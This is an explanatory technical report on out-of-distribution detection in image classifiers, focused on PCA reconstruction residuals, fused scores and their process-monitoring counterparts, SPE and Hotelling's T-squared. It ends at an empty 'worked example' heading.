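# Subspace residuals and reconstruction error as scores for out-of-distribution detection

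## Features, scores and thresholds

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). The task arises because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set held nothing related to crabs. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs, so that a person can check them or the system can decline to answer.

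Some detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final output. They fit a simple model (a flat subspace, a curved one, or a small network trained to copy its input) to the features of familiar inputs, and flag a new input when the model reproduces that input's features poorly.

In image classification, whether an image is OOD depends on the class of the object it shows. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a car, which is OOD for a classifier of animals. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier that has a dog class.

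### From an image to a probability

Take a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. The layers turn these into a feature: a vector *h* of 512 numbers, read off just before the classifier's last layer. That last layer holds a weight matrix *W*, with one column of 512 weights per class, and a bias vector *b* with one number per class. It computes

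$$\ell = W^\top h + b,$$

which gives ten raw scores, the logits. Each logit is large when the feature points in the direction of that class's weights. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Both steps lose information. Because the weights map 512 numbers to ten, the feature can move in many directions (the null space of the weights) without changing any logit. Softmax then returns the same probabilities whenever logits differ only by a constant added to all of them. For example, suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 6, 2 and 1, and another the logits 2, −2 and −3, which are each lower by 4. Softmax returns about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 for both images, so the probabilities don't show that the second image produced much weaker evidence for every class.

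A classifier can be confident about an input of no known class, partly because its softmax probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The exponential in the softmax also turns a modest lead in the logits into a probability close to 1. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports an average top probability of 91% when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise.

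There is also a theorem, proved by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, about networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts in each one as a linear map plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and each logit then changes linearly with the factor. Unless two classes share exactly the same linear map in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit for almost every starting input, and the top probability approaches 1.

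Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, as Hein and colleagues point out. The evidence for images comes from experiments like the one with noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the unbounded case by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes far from the training data. This requires changing the network, whereas most of the detectors that follow are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained network without changing it.

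### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade a detector

An OOD detector computes a single number *S(x)* for an input *x* and compares it with a threshold *λ*. In this report, a higher score means that the input is more likely OOD, so the detector flags *x* when *S(x)* > *λ* and accepts it as ID otherwise. Many papers use the opposite sign and call the result a confidence score. Multiplying both the score and the threshold by −1 converts between the two conventions without changing any decision.

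The threshold normally comes from ID data alone, since nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. It is usually set so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. FPR95 is the false positive rate at that threshold, or the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, so a lower value is better. For example, if 19 of 20 ID images score below 3.1, a threshold of 3.1 accepts 95% of them. If three of ten OOD images also score below 3.1, FPR95 is 30%.

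AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ID input. Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD images score 4, 5 and 8. The OOD images with scores 4 and 5 each outscore three ID images, and the one with score 8 outscores all four. The OOD image therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve OOD-ID pairs, and AUROC is 83%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%.

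Papers disagree about which inputs count as positive, and the choice changes what FPR95 measures. When ID is the positive class, FPR95 has the meaning given above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions of FPR95 are not interchangeable, but AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

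### Four baseline scores

The oldest of the standard baselines is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel. With the sign turned, it reads

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c.$$

The top probability works better as a score than the 91% on noise might suggest, because a detector only needs OOD inputs to receive lower top probabilities than ID inputs. In their experiments, OOD inputs usually did, even when the probabilities were far too high to take literally.

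The energy score puts back the common level of the logits that softmax removes. It is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and low values suggest an OOD input, so the detector uses its negative:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

The two three-class images above have identical probabilities, but their energy scores are 6.02 and 2.02. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, though it uses "energy" for the negative of this score. It gives a real example in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a top probability of 1.0 to an ID image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

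Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. That link is looser than it sounds, because the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits and does not by itself fix their common level. On images of textures, replacing the softmax score with energy improved their FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. This is possible because FPR95 measures performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it over the whole range. Energy remains a common component of detection scores. *TriScore* (2026), for example, keeps the formula but first subtracts each class's average logit, since some classes receive systematically larger logits than others.

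Both scores see only the logits. The next baseline works on the feature itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature *μ* of each class and one covariance matrix *Σ*, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around their class means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

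$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance divides the squared displacement along each principal axis by the variance of the training data along that axis, so even a small displacement can add a lot to the score where the training data varies little. If the features have a standard deviation of 3 units along one axis and 0.5 along another, a displacement of 1.5 units adds 0.25 to the score on the first axis and 9 on the second.

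The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the features of each class for normality in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, and the features failed the test. A later variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1, which is meant to make the features fit the Gaussian assumption better. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on that variant. The name "Mahalanobis" also refers to more than one detector. Lee and colleagues' full method perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers, whereas Wang and colleagues use only the final feature vector.

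Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. They scale each feature to length 1, writing *z* for the result, store the scaled features of the training set, and measure the distance from the test feature to its *k*-th closest neighbour among them:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

They use *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100. Scaling the features is essential, and they report that the distance between unscaled features of a standard classifier performs poorly.

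### The image sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These three mostly serve as the ID data. Four other sets are often used as OOD data for ImageNet-1K classifiers.

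| OOD set | Images | Content | Share showing an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | Objects and surfaces showing one of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants from 110 species | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs from Flickr, checked one by one | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Images from the larger ImageNet-21K that a classifier labelled with high confidence | 20.2% |

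The last column comes from *In or Out?*, in which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each set for objects that belong to an ImageNet-1K class. For instance, a photograph labelled "striped" may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet-1K class. Wang and colleagues had already removed four overlapping patterns from Textures, leaving 5,160 images, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ImageNet-1K objects in 20% of that version. On ImageNet-O, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of nearly 20%, because it would correctly accept the images that contain such objects and the evaluation would count them as errors.

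ImageNet-O also includes only images on which a classifier was confident, which puts softmax scores in particular at a disadvantage. When a feature-based score beats the maximum softmax probability on this dataset, part of the margin comes from how the images were selected.

Researchers also sort OOD sets by difficulty. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ clearly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD.

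This rule doesn't work for ImageNet-1K, because its thousand classes are too varied for "similar" to have an obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They classed Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD and two harder sets as near-OOD. One of the harder sets is NINCO, a hand-cleaned collection built by Bitterwolf and colleagues. ImageNet-O is in neither group. "Near" on ImageNet thus partly means "hard for the detectors of 2023", and a new detector with different weaknesses might rank the sets differently. The split is still standard, and Genç et al. (2026) use it, for example, in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*.

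Some OOD data is harder to detect than near-OOD data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes "adjacent" OOD data, where almost everything in the image is familiar, such as the same face with an expression that is not among the training classes.

### The low-dimension assumption

Subspace detectors assume that in-distribution (ID) features occupy only a few of the available dimensions and that unfamiliar inputs produce features that extend into the others. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

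Wang and colleagues say only that the first half is "generally assumed". Neural collapse, a tendency that Papyan and colleagues observed late in training, offers a theoretical reason for it. As *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises it, the features of each class gather at their class mean, and the means of *C* classes spread out evenly over *C* − 1 dimensions. Under complete collapse, the CIFAR-10 features described above would occupy 9 of their 512 dimensions. Complete collapse is a limiting case, and a network that stops short of it keeps some spread within each class. The argument also needs more feature dimensions than classes. Some vision transformers have fewer feature dimensions than ImageNet-1K has classes, so collapse gives no reason to expect any empty directions in their features.

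The assumption that OOD features fall outside the region ID features occupy has weaker support in theory. Ordinary training never shows the network an OOD input, so nothing stops it from placing one in the middle of that region. Methods also differ in which directions they treat as informative. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) holds that OOD deviations lie mostly in the directions that ID features leave unused. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explores the idea that some directions mainly carry nuisance variation. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions of greatest variation and discards the rest before computing a score. This would remove most of the OOD signal if the discarded directions held it. *Subspace Learning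 with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses example outliers to learn one subspace for ID features and another for outliers, with a penalty that keeps the two apart.

Wang and colleagues fitted a 1,000-dimensional subspace to the ID features of an ImageNet-1K network and measured how much of each OOD feature fell outside it. The average length of this residual was 8.16 for Textures, 5.16 for ImageNet-O, 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 4.65 for iNaturalist, so the second half of the assumption holds much more strongly for Textures than for the other three sets. Their own detector lost its lead over rival methods on the plant images of iNaturalist, and they suspect that the small residual is the reason.

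## The principal-component residual

Wang and colleagues measured those residuals with PCA, which is enough to build a complete detector. The detector needs a trained network and a sample of its training images, but no class labels or OOD examples.

### From training features to a score

The network computes a feature $h_i$ of $d$ numbers for each of $N$ training images. The detector then needs their mean and covariance matrix:

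$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top.$$

Here *μ* is the mean of the training features from all classes, so *Σ* describes how features spread around one common centre, whereas the Mahalanobis score uses the spread around each class mean. The eigenvectors of *Σ* are *d* perpendicular unit vectors, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the training features along its eigenvector. The detector keeps the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix *U*, which span the principal subspace.

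To score a test feature *h*, the detector subtracts the mean, giving *v* = *h* − *μ*. It computes the *k* coordinates *Uᵀv* and then multiplies them by *U*, which rebuilds a full-length vector from those coordinates alone. The score is the distance between *v* and the rebuilt vector:

$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \lVert (I - UU^\top)(h-\mu) \rVert.$$

If a centred feature is *v* = (3, 4, 12) and the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0). The residual is (0, 0, 12), and the score is its length, 12.

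No flat surface of dimension *k* has a smaller average squared error on the training features than the one through their mean along the top *k* principal components. This error equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so if the kept directions hold 95% of the variance, the average squared residual of a training feature is 5% of its average squared distance from the mean.

### A shortcut, and what it costs

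The detector can get the score without rebuilding anything. The rebuilt vector and the residual are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to ‖*v*‖². The columns of *U* are perpendicular and have length 1, which means *UᵀU* = *I* and

$$\lVert UU^\top v\rVert^2 = v^\top U(U^\top U)U^\top v = \lVert U^\top v\rVert^2.$$

The squared score is then

$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x)^2 = \lVert h-\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert U^\top(h-\mu)\rVert^2.$$

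In the example this is 169 − 25 = 144, or 12 squared. When the residual is tiny compared with the feature, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses precision. Projecting *v* onto the discarded directions avoids this loss and gives the same score, as *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) proves.

The shortcut takes about *kd* multiplications per image, and the detector stores only *U* and *μ*, which together contain (*k* + 1)*d* numbers. With *k* = 256 and the 2,048-dimensional features of a ResNet-50, that is about 526,000 numbers, or 2.1 megabytes in single precision. Neither the computation nor the storage grows with the size of the training set, as both do for a nearest-neighbour detector. On ImageNet-1K, Fang and colleagues measured about 22 MiB of storage and 0.035 milliseconds per image for a PCA detector on length-normalised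 features, compared with about 20 GiB and 15.59 milliseconds for the nearest-neighbour detector.

Fitting doesn't require the whole training set either. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, used only 20% of the training data for fitting with a CIFAR-100 network. AUROC fell by less than one point in most cases and by more than five in a few.

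### Long features and short ones

The score is a length, so it depends on the feature's length as well as its direction. Shrinking the feature (3, 4, 12) tenfold reduces its residual from 12 to 1.2 without changing its direction. The feature (6, 9, 2) points nearly along the plane, but its residual is 2, so it gets a higher outlier score than the shrunken feature.

Dividing the residual by the length of the centred feature reverses that order. The relative residual of (3, 4, 12) is 12/13, or 0.92, before and after shrinking, while that of (6, 9, 2) is 2/11, or 0.18. The ratio is the sine of the angle *θ* between the centred feature and the subspace, and the plain score is the product

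$$S_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \lVert h-\mu\rVert\,\sin\theta.$$

In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this product to explain why the plain errors of ID and OOD images overlapped heavily. They fitted a 256-dimensional subspace to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from iNaturalist, Textures, and two collections of scene photographs, SUN and Places. The angles were smaller for ID images, as expected, but ID features also lay further from the mean, so the two differences largely cancelled in the product.

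They also estimated that the average squared distance from the mean is at least 393 for ID features, and at most 334 to 388 for the four OOD sets, depending on the set. These bounds depend on an assumed family of skewed distributions, and the margin for Textures is only about 1%. Their histograms of the measured distances show the same tendency without the assumption. They leave open why ID features vary more.

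Their remedy is to divide the error by the length of the original feature:

$$r(x) = \frac{\lVert (I-UU^\top)(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

By their own account this "regularised" error still separates ID from OOD images only weakly, so they combine it with another score. With energy, and with the sign turned so that high values suggest OOD, the combination is

$$S(x) = -(1-r(x))\,\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

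A log-sum of 10 falls to 9 if *r* is 0.1 and to 6 if *r* is 0.4. With multiplication, the user has no weight to tune, but the method makes sense only while the log-sum is positive. Guan and colleagues also applied the factor to the maximum softmax probability and to two methods that modify the feature before computing energy: ReAct, which clips large activations, and BATS, which confines them to a typical range. The table shows averages over the four OOD sets.

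| Base score | FPR95 alone | FPR95 fused | AUROC alone | AUROC fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.95% | 62.71% | 81.99% | 84.60% |
| Energy | 58.41% | 49.50% | 86.17% | 88.81% |
| BATS | 44.01% | 33.23% | 90.69% | 92.56% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 18.66% | 92.95% | 95.78% |

The gains behind these averages are uneven. Combining the factor with energy lowered FPR95 from 53.72% to 29.33% on Textures, but only from 64.92% to 64.13% on Places. On a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, adding the factor to BATS slightly raised FPR95 on both iNaturalist and Places. The supplement by Guan and colleagues shows similarly mixed results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. Compared with ReAct alone, the fused score cut FPR95 from 43.10% to 24.80% on house numbers but raised it from 70.80% to 79.83% on scene photographs.

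The plain residual isn't always as weak as it was in Guan and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues tested it, without dividing by length, on BiT, a large ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K. Its average AUROC was 84.14%, against 78.48% for energy. It scored 97.66% on Textures, 81.57% on ImageNet-O, 80.58% on OpenImage-O and 76.76% on iNaturalist, and ranking the datasets by average residual length gives the same order. On a vision transformer, energy did better, averaging 94.90% against 92.93% for the residual. Wang and colleagues used a different network from Guan and colleagues, a different origin and a much larger *k*, and we can't tell from the two sets of results which of these mattered most.

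### Origin and normalisation

PCA measures the residual from a flat surface through the mean. Wang and colleagues replace the mean with the point

$$o = -(W^\top)^{+}b,$$

where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse. Measured from this point, the logits need no bias term, because *Wᵀ*(*h* − *o*) equals *Wᵀh* + *b*. This suits their detector, virtual-logit matching, which turns the residual into an extra logit. The identity holds exactly if the weight vectors of the classes are linearly independent. They can't be when a network has more classes than feature dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse then gives only the closest fit.

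Moving the origin can change which directions the method keeps. Suppose familiar features cluster around (10, 0) and vary mainly along the second axis, and let *k* = 1. With the mean as origin, PCA keeps the line through (10, 0) parallel to the second axis. With (0, 0) as origin, the distance to the cluster outweighs the variation within it, so the method keeps the first axis. A feature at (4, 0), which is the average feature scaled down, has a residual of 6 from the mean-centred line and 0 from the uncentred one. For a feature at (10, 3), the residuals are 0 and 3 respectively. In hundreds of dimensions the choice usually matters less, because the uncentred subspace uses only about one of its *k* directions to capture the mean.

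The origin also determines whether dividing by length removes the effect of a feature's scale. It does when the origin is zero, but not when the origin is the mean. In that case, as *h* shrinks towards zero, the numerator of *r* approaches the length of the part of *μ* outside the subspace, while the denominator approaches zero, so *r* grows. The regularised error therefore tends to be higher for very short features, whatever their direction. OOD features are shorter on average, so some of the regularised error's benefit may come from length.

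*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes a related detector, NeCo, which uses the relative length of the part of the feature inside the principal subspace. If this ratio and the residual ratio use the same origin and denominator, their squares add up to 1, so ranking inputs by one reverses the ranking by the other.

Fang and colleagues instead scale every feature to length 1 before fitting PCA, so the mean and directions also come from scaled features. On a ResNet-50 with standard training, this version reached an AUROC of 98.29% on Textures but only 73.83% on Places, so normalisation did not remove the dependence on the type of OOD data. Its average AUROC of 83.86% was below energy's 86.17%. When fused with energy using Guan and colleagues' method, it had an average FPR95 of 47.02%, compared with 49.50% for the regularised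 error. When fused with ReAct, it was slightly worse, at 19.73% against 18.66%. Dividing by feature length before rather than after PCA seems to make little difference once the score is fused with another.

### How many directions to keep

If *k* is too small, the residual includes ordinary variation among ID features, which raises their scores. Making *k* too large lowers the scores of OOD inputs, because the subspace then includes directions along which their features differ from ID features. At *k* = *d*, every input has an error of zero.

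The usual rule is to keep enough directions to capture a chosen share of the variance, but the share is arbitrary and the resulting *k* can vary a lot. Guan and colleagues aimed for about 90% of the feature signal, which led them to keep 256 of 2,048 dimensions for the ResNet-50 and 9 of 512 for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Nine is also the number expected under complete neural collapse. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo report needing 29 of 512 dimensions to capture 99.5% of the variance in a late layer of a ResNet-18, also trained on CIFAR-10.

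Wang and colleagues suggest setting the dimension of the principal subspace to the number of classes, reasoning that each class occupies roughly one direction. For networks with fewer feature dimensions than classes, they recommend between one third and two thirds of the feature dimension. They used 1,000 for BiT and 512 for their vision transformer.

A third option is to try several values on held-out OOD images. Ndiour and colleagues (2020) set the retained variance this way, using a dataset they left out of testing: Tiny ImageNet, a set of downsized photographs in 200 classes. This does not change the network, but the detector then depends on OOD data as well as ID data, and a value that suits one kind of OOD image may not suit the kind that appears later.

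Guan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both find that performance changes little over a wide range of *k*. Guan and colleagues' detector still worked well when the subspace preserved only 70% of the signal. But both groups tested fused scores, to which the logits contribute at any *k*, so their results are weaker evidence about the residual alone.

### Which layer, and one subspace or many

PCA works on the output of any layer once its values are arranged in a single vector. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, call the resulting score the feature reconstruction error. They tested it on three layers of three networks, with a separate subspace for each class. The OOD data included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and LSUN (photographs of scenes). The table gives AUROC in percent for each layer, starting with the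 one nearest the output.

| Training data and network | OOD data | Late layer | Middle layer | Early layer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 96.7 | 48.5 | 77.2 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | LSUN | 95.3 | 65.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | SVHN | 79.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | LSUN | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 84.7 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 85.2 | 93.0 |
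| SVHN, ResNet-20 | LSUN | 96.0 | 94.5 | 90.1 | 92.5 |

No layer was best in every case. The late layer gave the highest AUROC for the SVHN network but the lowest of the three for the CIFAR-100 network. At the middle layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the residual's AUROC on house numbers was slightly below chance, while the Mahalanobis score reached 86.4% there.

This may be partly because that layer's features leave little space unused. Across the whole training set, capturing 99.5% of their variance takes 239 of 256 dimensions, compared with 29 of 512 in the late layer. Ndiour and colleagues attribute such failures to curved structure that a flat subspace can't follow, and kernel PCA, a curved version of the method, did raise the AUROC to 92.4%. But the AUROC with ordinary PCA was below 50%, which means that the house numbers tended to have smaller errors than the CIFAR-10 images. Shorter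 feature vectors would produce that result, because this score does not correct for length.

The best layer also depends on what the detector is for. *FRE* (Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the error to locate defects in photographs of manufactured parts. A convolutional layer computes several values, or channels, at each position of a grid laid over the image, so averaging the error over the channels at each position maps the error across the image. Layers near the middle of the network located defects best in every network tested. Early layers capture little about the object, and late layers preserve little information about position. Combining the maps from three neighbouring layers of a ResNet-50 raised the AUROC for individual pixels from 97.8% to 98.2%.

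Whether to fit one subspace or one per class depends largely on how much data each class has. A single subspace needs no labels and can use every training image, but classes may vary along different directions. In a small network that Ndiour and colleagues trained on four handwritten digits, one digit's features spread mainly along an axis that the others hardly used. A shared subspace has to include that axis, so its residual does not measure unusual variation along it in the other three digits.

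Separate subspaces for each class avoid this, but each is estimated from fewer images. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 training images per class, so the centred features of one class can span at most about 1,279 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions, even if the true distribution spans more. The class is unknown at test time, so the detector can take the smallest residual over all classes or use the subspace of the class that the network predicts.

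### Unfamiliar features inside the subspace

The residual measures only distance from the principal subspace. A feature *μ* + *Ua* scores zero however large the coordinates *a* are. In the three-dimensional example, the centred feature (300, 400, 0) scores zero even if no training feature lies more than 20 units from the mean.

A feature can escape detection without having a residual of exactly zero, which is rare in practice. The centred feature (300, 400, 1) has a residual of 1, lower than the 2 of the ordinary feature (6, 9, 2). Dividing the residual by the feature's length worsens the problem, since the ratio is only 0.002. This ratio shrinks as a feature moves further out within the subspace, so the feature looks more familiar.

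The residual can also miss an OOD feature close to the mean. Suppose the centred features of two classes cluster around −5 and +5 on the first axis, and both classes vary along the second. A shared subspace contains both axes, so a feature halfway between the clusters scores zero although no training feature lies near it. If each class instead has its own line, running through the centre of its cluster and parallel to the second axis, the same feature has a residual of 5. An OOD feature that lies on one of these lines still scores zero, however far it is from the training features.

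Ndiour and colleagues describe the opposite case in their 2020 paper. An OOD feature may lie far from the subspace and still project onto a point among the training features. Its residual is then large, but a score computed only from the projection cannot detect it. They therefore treat the residual and the likelihood within the subspace as complementary. On the CIFAR-10 layer where the residual had an AUROC of 48.5% against house numbers, the likelihood under one Gaussian distribution per class, fitted inside the subspace, reached 88.8%. On the late layer, the residual reached 96.7% and the likelihood 95.0%. They reported the two scores separately and left combining them to future work, although industrial process monitoring already commonly paired the residual with Hotelling's T-squared, which measures displacement inside the subspace.

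## Squared prediction error and Hotelling's T-squared in process monitoring

Industrial plants had used squared prediction error and Hotelling's T-squared together for decades before anyone computed them on neural network features. The practice grew out of statistical process control, which Walter Shewhart pioneered in the twentieth century. *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* (Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues, 2016) describes the goal of statistical process control as distinguishing a system's natural variation from variation with a special cause, such as a fault. The basic tool is the control chart, which plots one measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit.

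### From one chart per sensor to two charts

A plant with 50 sensors could run one control chart for each. If each chart gave a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would give a false alarm about 39% of the time. Separate charts also miss faults that only affect how the sensors relate to each other. In a sealed vessel of gas, for example, pressure rises with temperature. A fairly high temperature together with a fairly low pressure suggests a leak, even if both readings are within their usual ranges.

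The T-squared (T²) control chart, which Harold Hotelling described in 1947, combines all the sensor readings into one number. In its original form, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, calculated using the covariance of the sensors. The method works badly when sensors nearly duplicate each other. For example, the difference between two thermometers in the same pipe hardly varies, so the statistic divides by a variance close to zero, and a small error in estimating that variance changes the result a lot. Camacho and colleagues recommend methods such as PCA for such data.

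Engineers usually first scale each sensor's readings to mean 0 and variance 1, since a pressure in pascals would otherwise outweigh a temperature in degrees. They then fit PCA to data from a period of normal operation and keep *k* directions. Very few are often enough. In *Instrumentation Monitoring Using Multivariate Statistical Projection Methods*, Leger, Garland and colleagues needed one to four for each group of redundant pressure-based transmitters at a nuclear power station.

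For a new set of readings *x*, let $t_i$ be its coordinate along the *i*-th kept direction and $\lambda_i$ the variance of the normal data along that direction. The two statistics are

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert (I-UU^\top)(x-\mu)\rVert^2.$$

The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) is the square of the residual length from the previous section.

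T² is large when the readings move together in the usual way but unusually far, as when temperature and pressure are both well above normal. A deliberate change in production rate can also raise T², so a high value doesn't always mean that something has broken. SPE is large when the readings stop moving together, as in the leak. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) therefore treats SPE as the main indicator of novel events.

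### Where the limits come from

If the coordinates follow a Gaussian distribution with known variances, T² is a sum of *k* squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) takes its limit from this distribution. In practice the mean and variances are estimates from *N* normal readings, and the limit for new readings then comes from the F-distribution:

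$$T^2_{\lim} = \frac{k(N^2-1)}{N(N-k)}\,F_{k,\,N-k;\,\alpha}.$$

Here *α* is the false alarm rate that the operator accepts. With *k* = 2 and *α* = 5%, the limit is 7.88 for 20 training readings and 6.30 for 100, and it approaches the chi-squared value of 5.99 as *N* grows. The training readings need a different limit, based on the beta distribution, because they were used to estimate the mean and variances in the statistic.

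Camacho and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with the central limit theorem, since each coordinate is a weighted sum of many sensor readings. The argument is weaker when a few common causes drive all the sensors, which is also what makes PCA useful. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes, illustrates the possible error. Its monitor uses 42 variables and 3,040 samples of simulated normal operation. The theoretical 99% limit for T² was 42.1, but the 99th percentile of the training values was 67.9, so the theoretical limit would have flagged too many normal samples. For SPE the two values were much closer, at 4.78 and 5.07. *OperAItor* uses the larger value for each statistic.

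The limit for SPE is harder to derive. For Gaussian readings, SPE is a sum of squared normal variables with different variances, and its quantiles have no simple formula. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, found an approximation that needs only three sums over the discarded eigenvalues:

$$\theta_n = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^n \quad (n=1,2,3), \qquad h_0 = 1-\frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2},$$

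$$\text{SPE}_{\lim} = \theta_1\left[\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{2\theta_2h_0^2}}{\theta_1}+1+\frac{\theta_2h_0(h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}.$$

A standard normal variable exceeds $z_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$, so $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 5%. SPE has mean $\theta_1$ and variance $2\theta_2$, and $\theta_3$ reflects its skewness. Raising SPE to the power $h_0$ removes most of the skew and leaves a roughly normal variable. The derivation also assumes that the covariance matrix is known, which Jackson and Mudholkar consider reasonable for many quality-control applications.

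A simpler approximation, due to Box, treats SPE as a constant *g* times a chi-squared variable with *h* degrees of freedom. Matching the mean and variance gives $g=\theta_2/\theta_1$ and $h=\theta_1^2/\theta_2$. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) uses a limit of this type, with *h* written in terms of the mean and variance of SPE.

An engineer can also set both limits without assuming a distribution. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025), which monitors whole curves instead of single readings, fits the model on part of the normal data and sets the limits at quantiles of the two statistics on the rest. Choosing an OOD detection threshold that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs follows the same method. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) estimates a smooth density for each statistic and derives the 99% limit from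 it.

### A worked example

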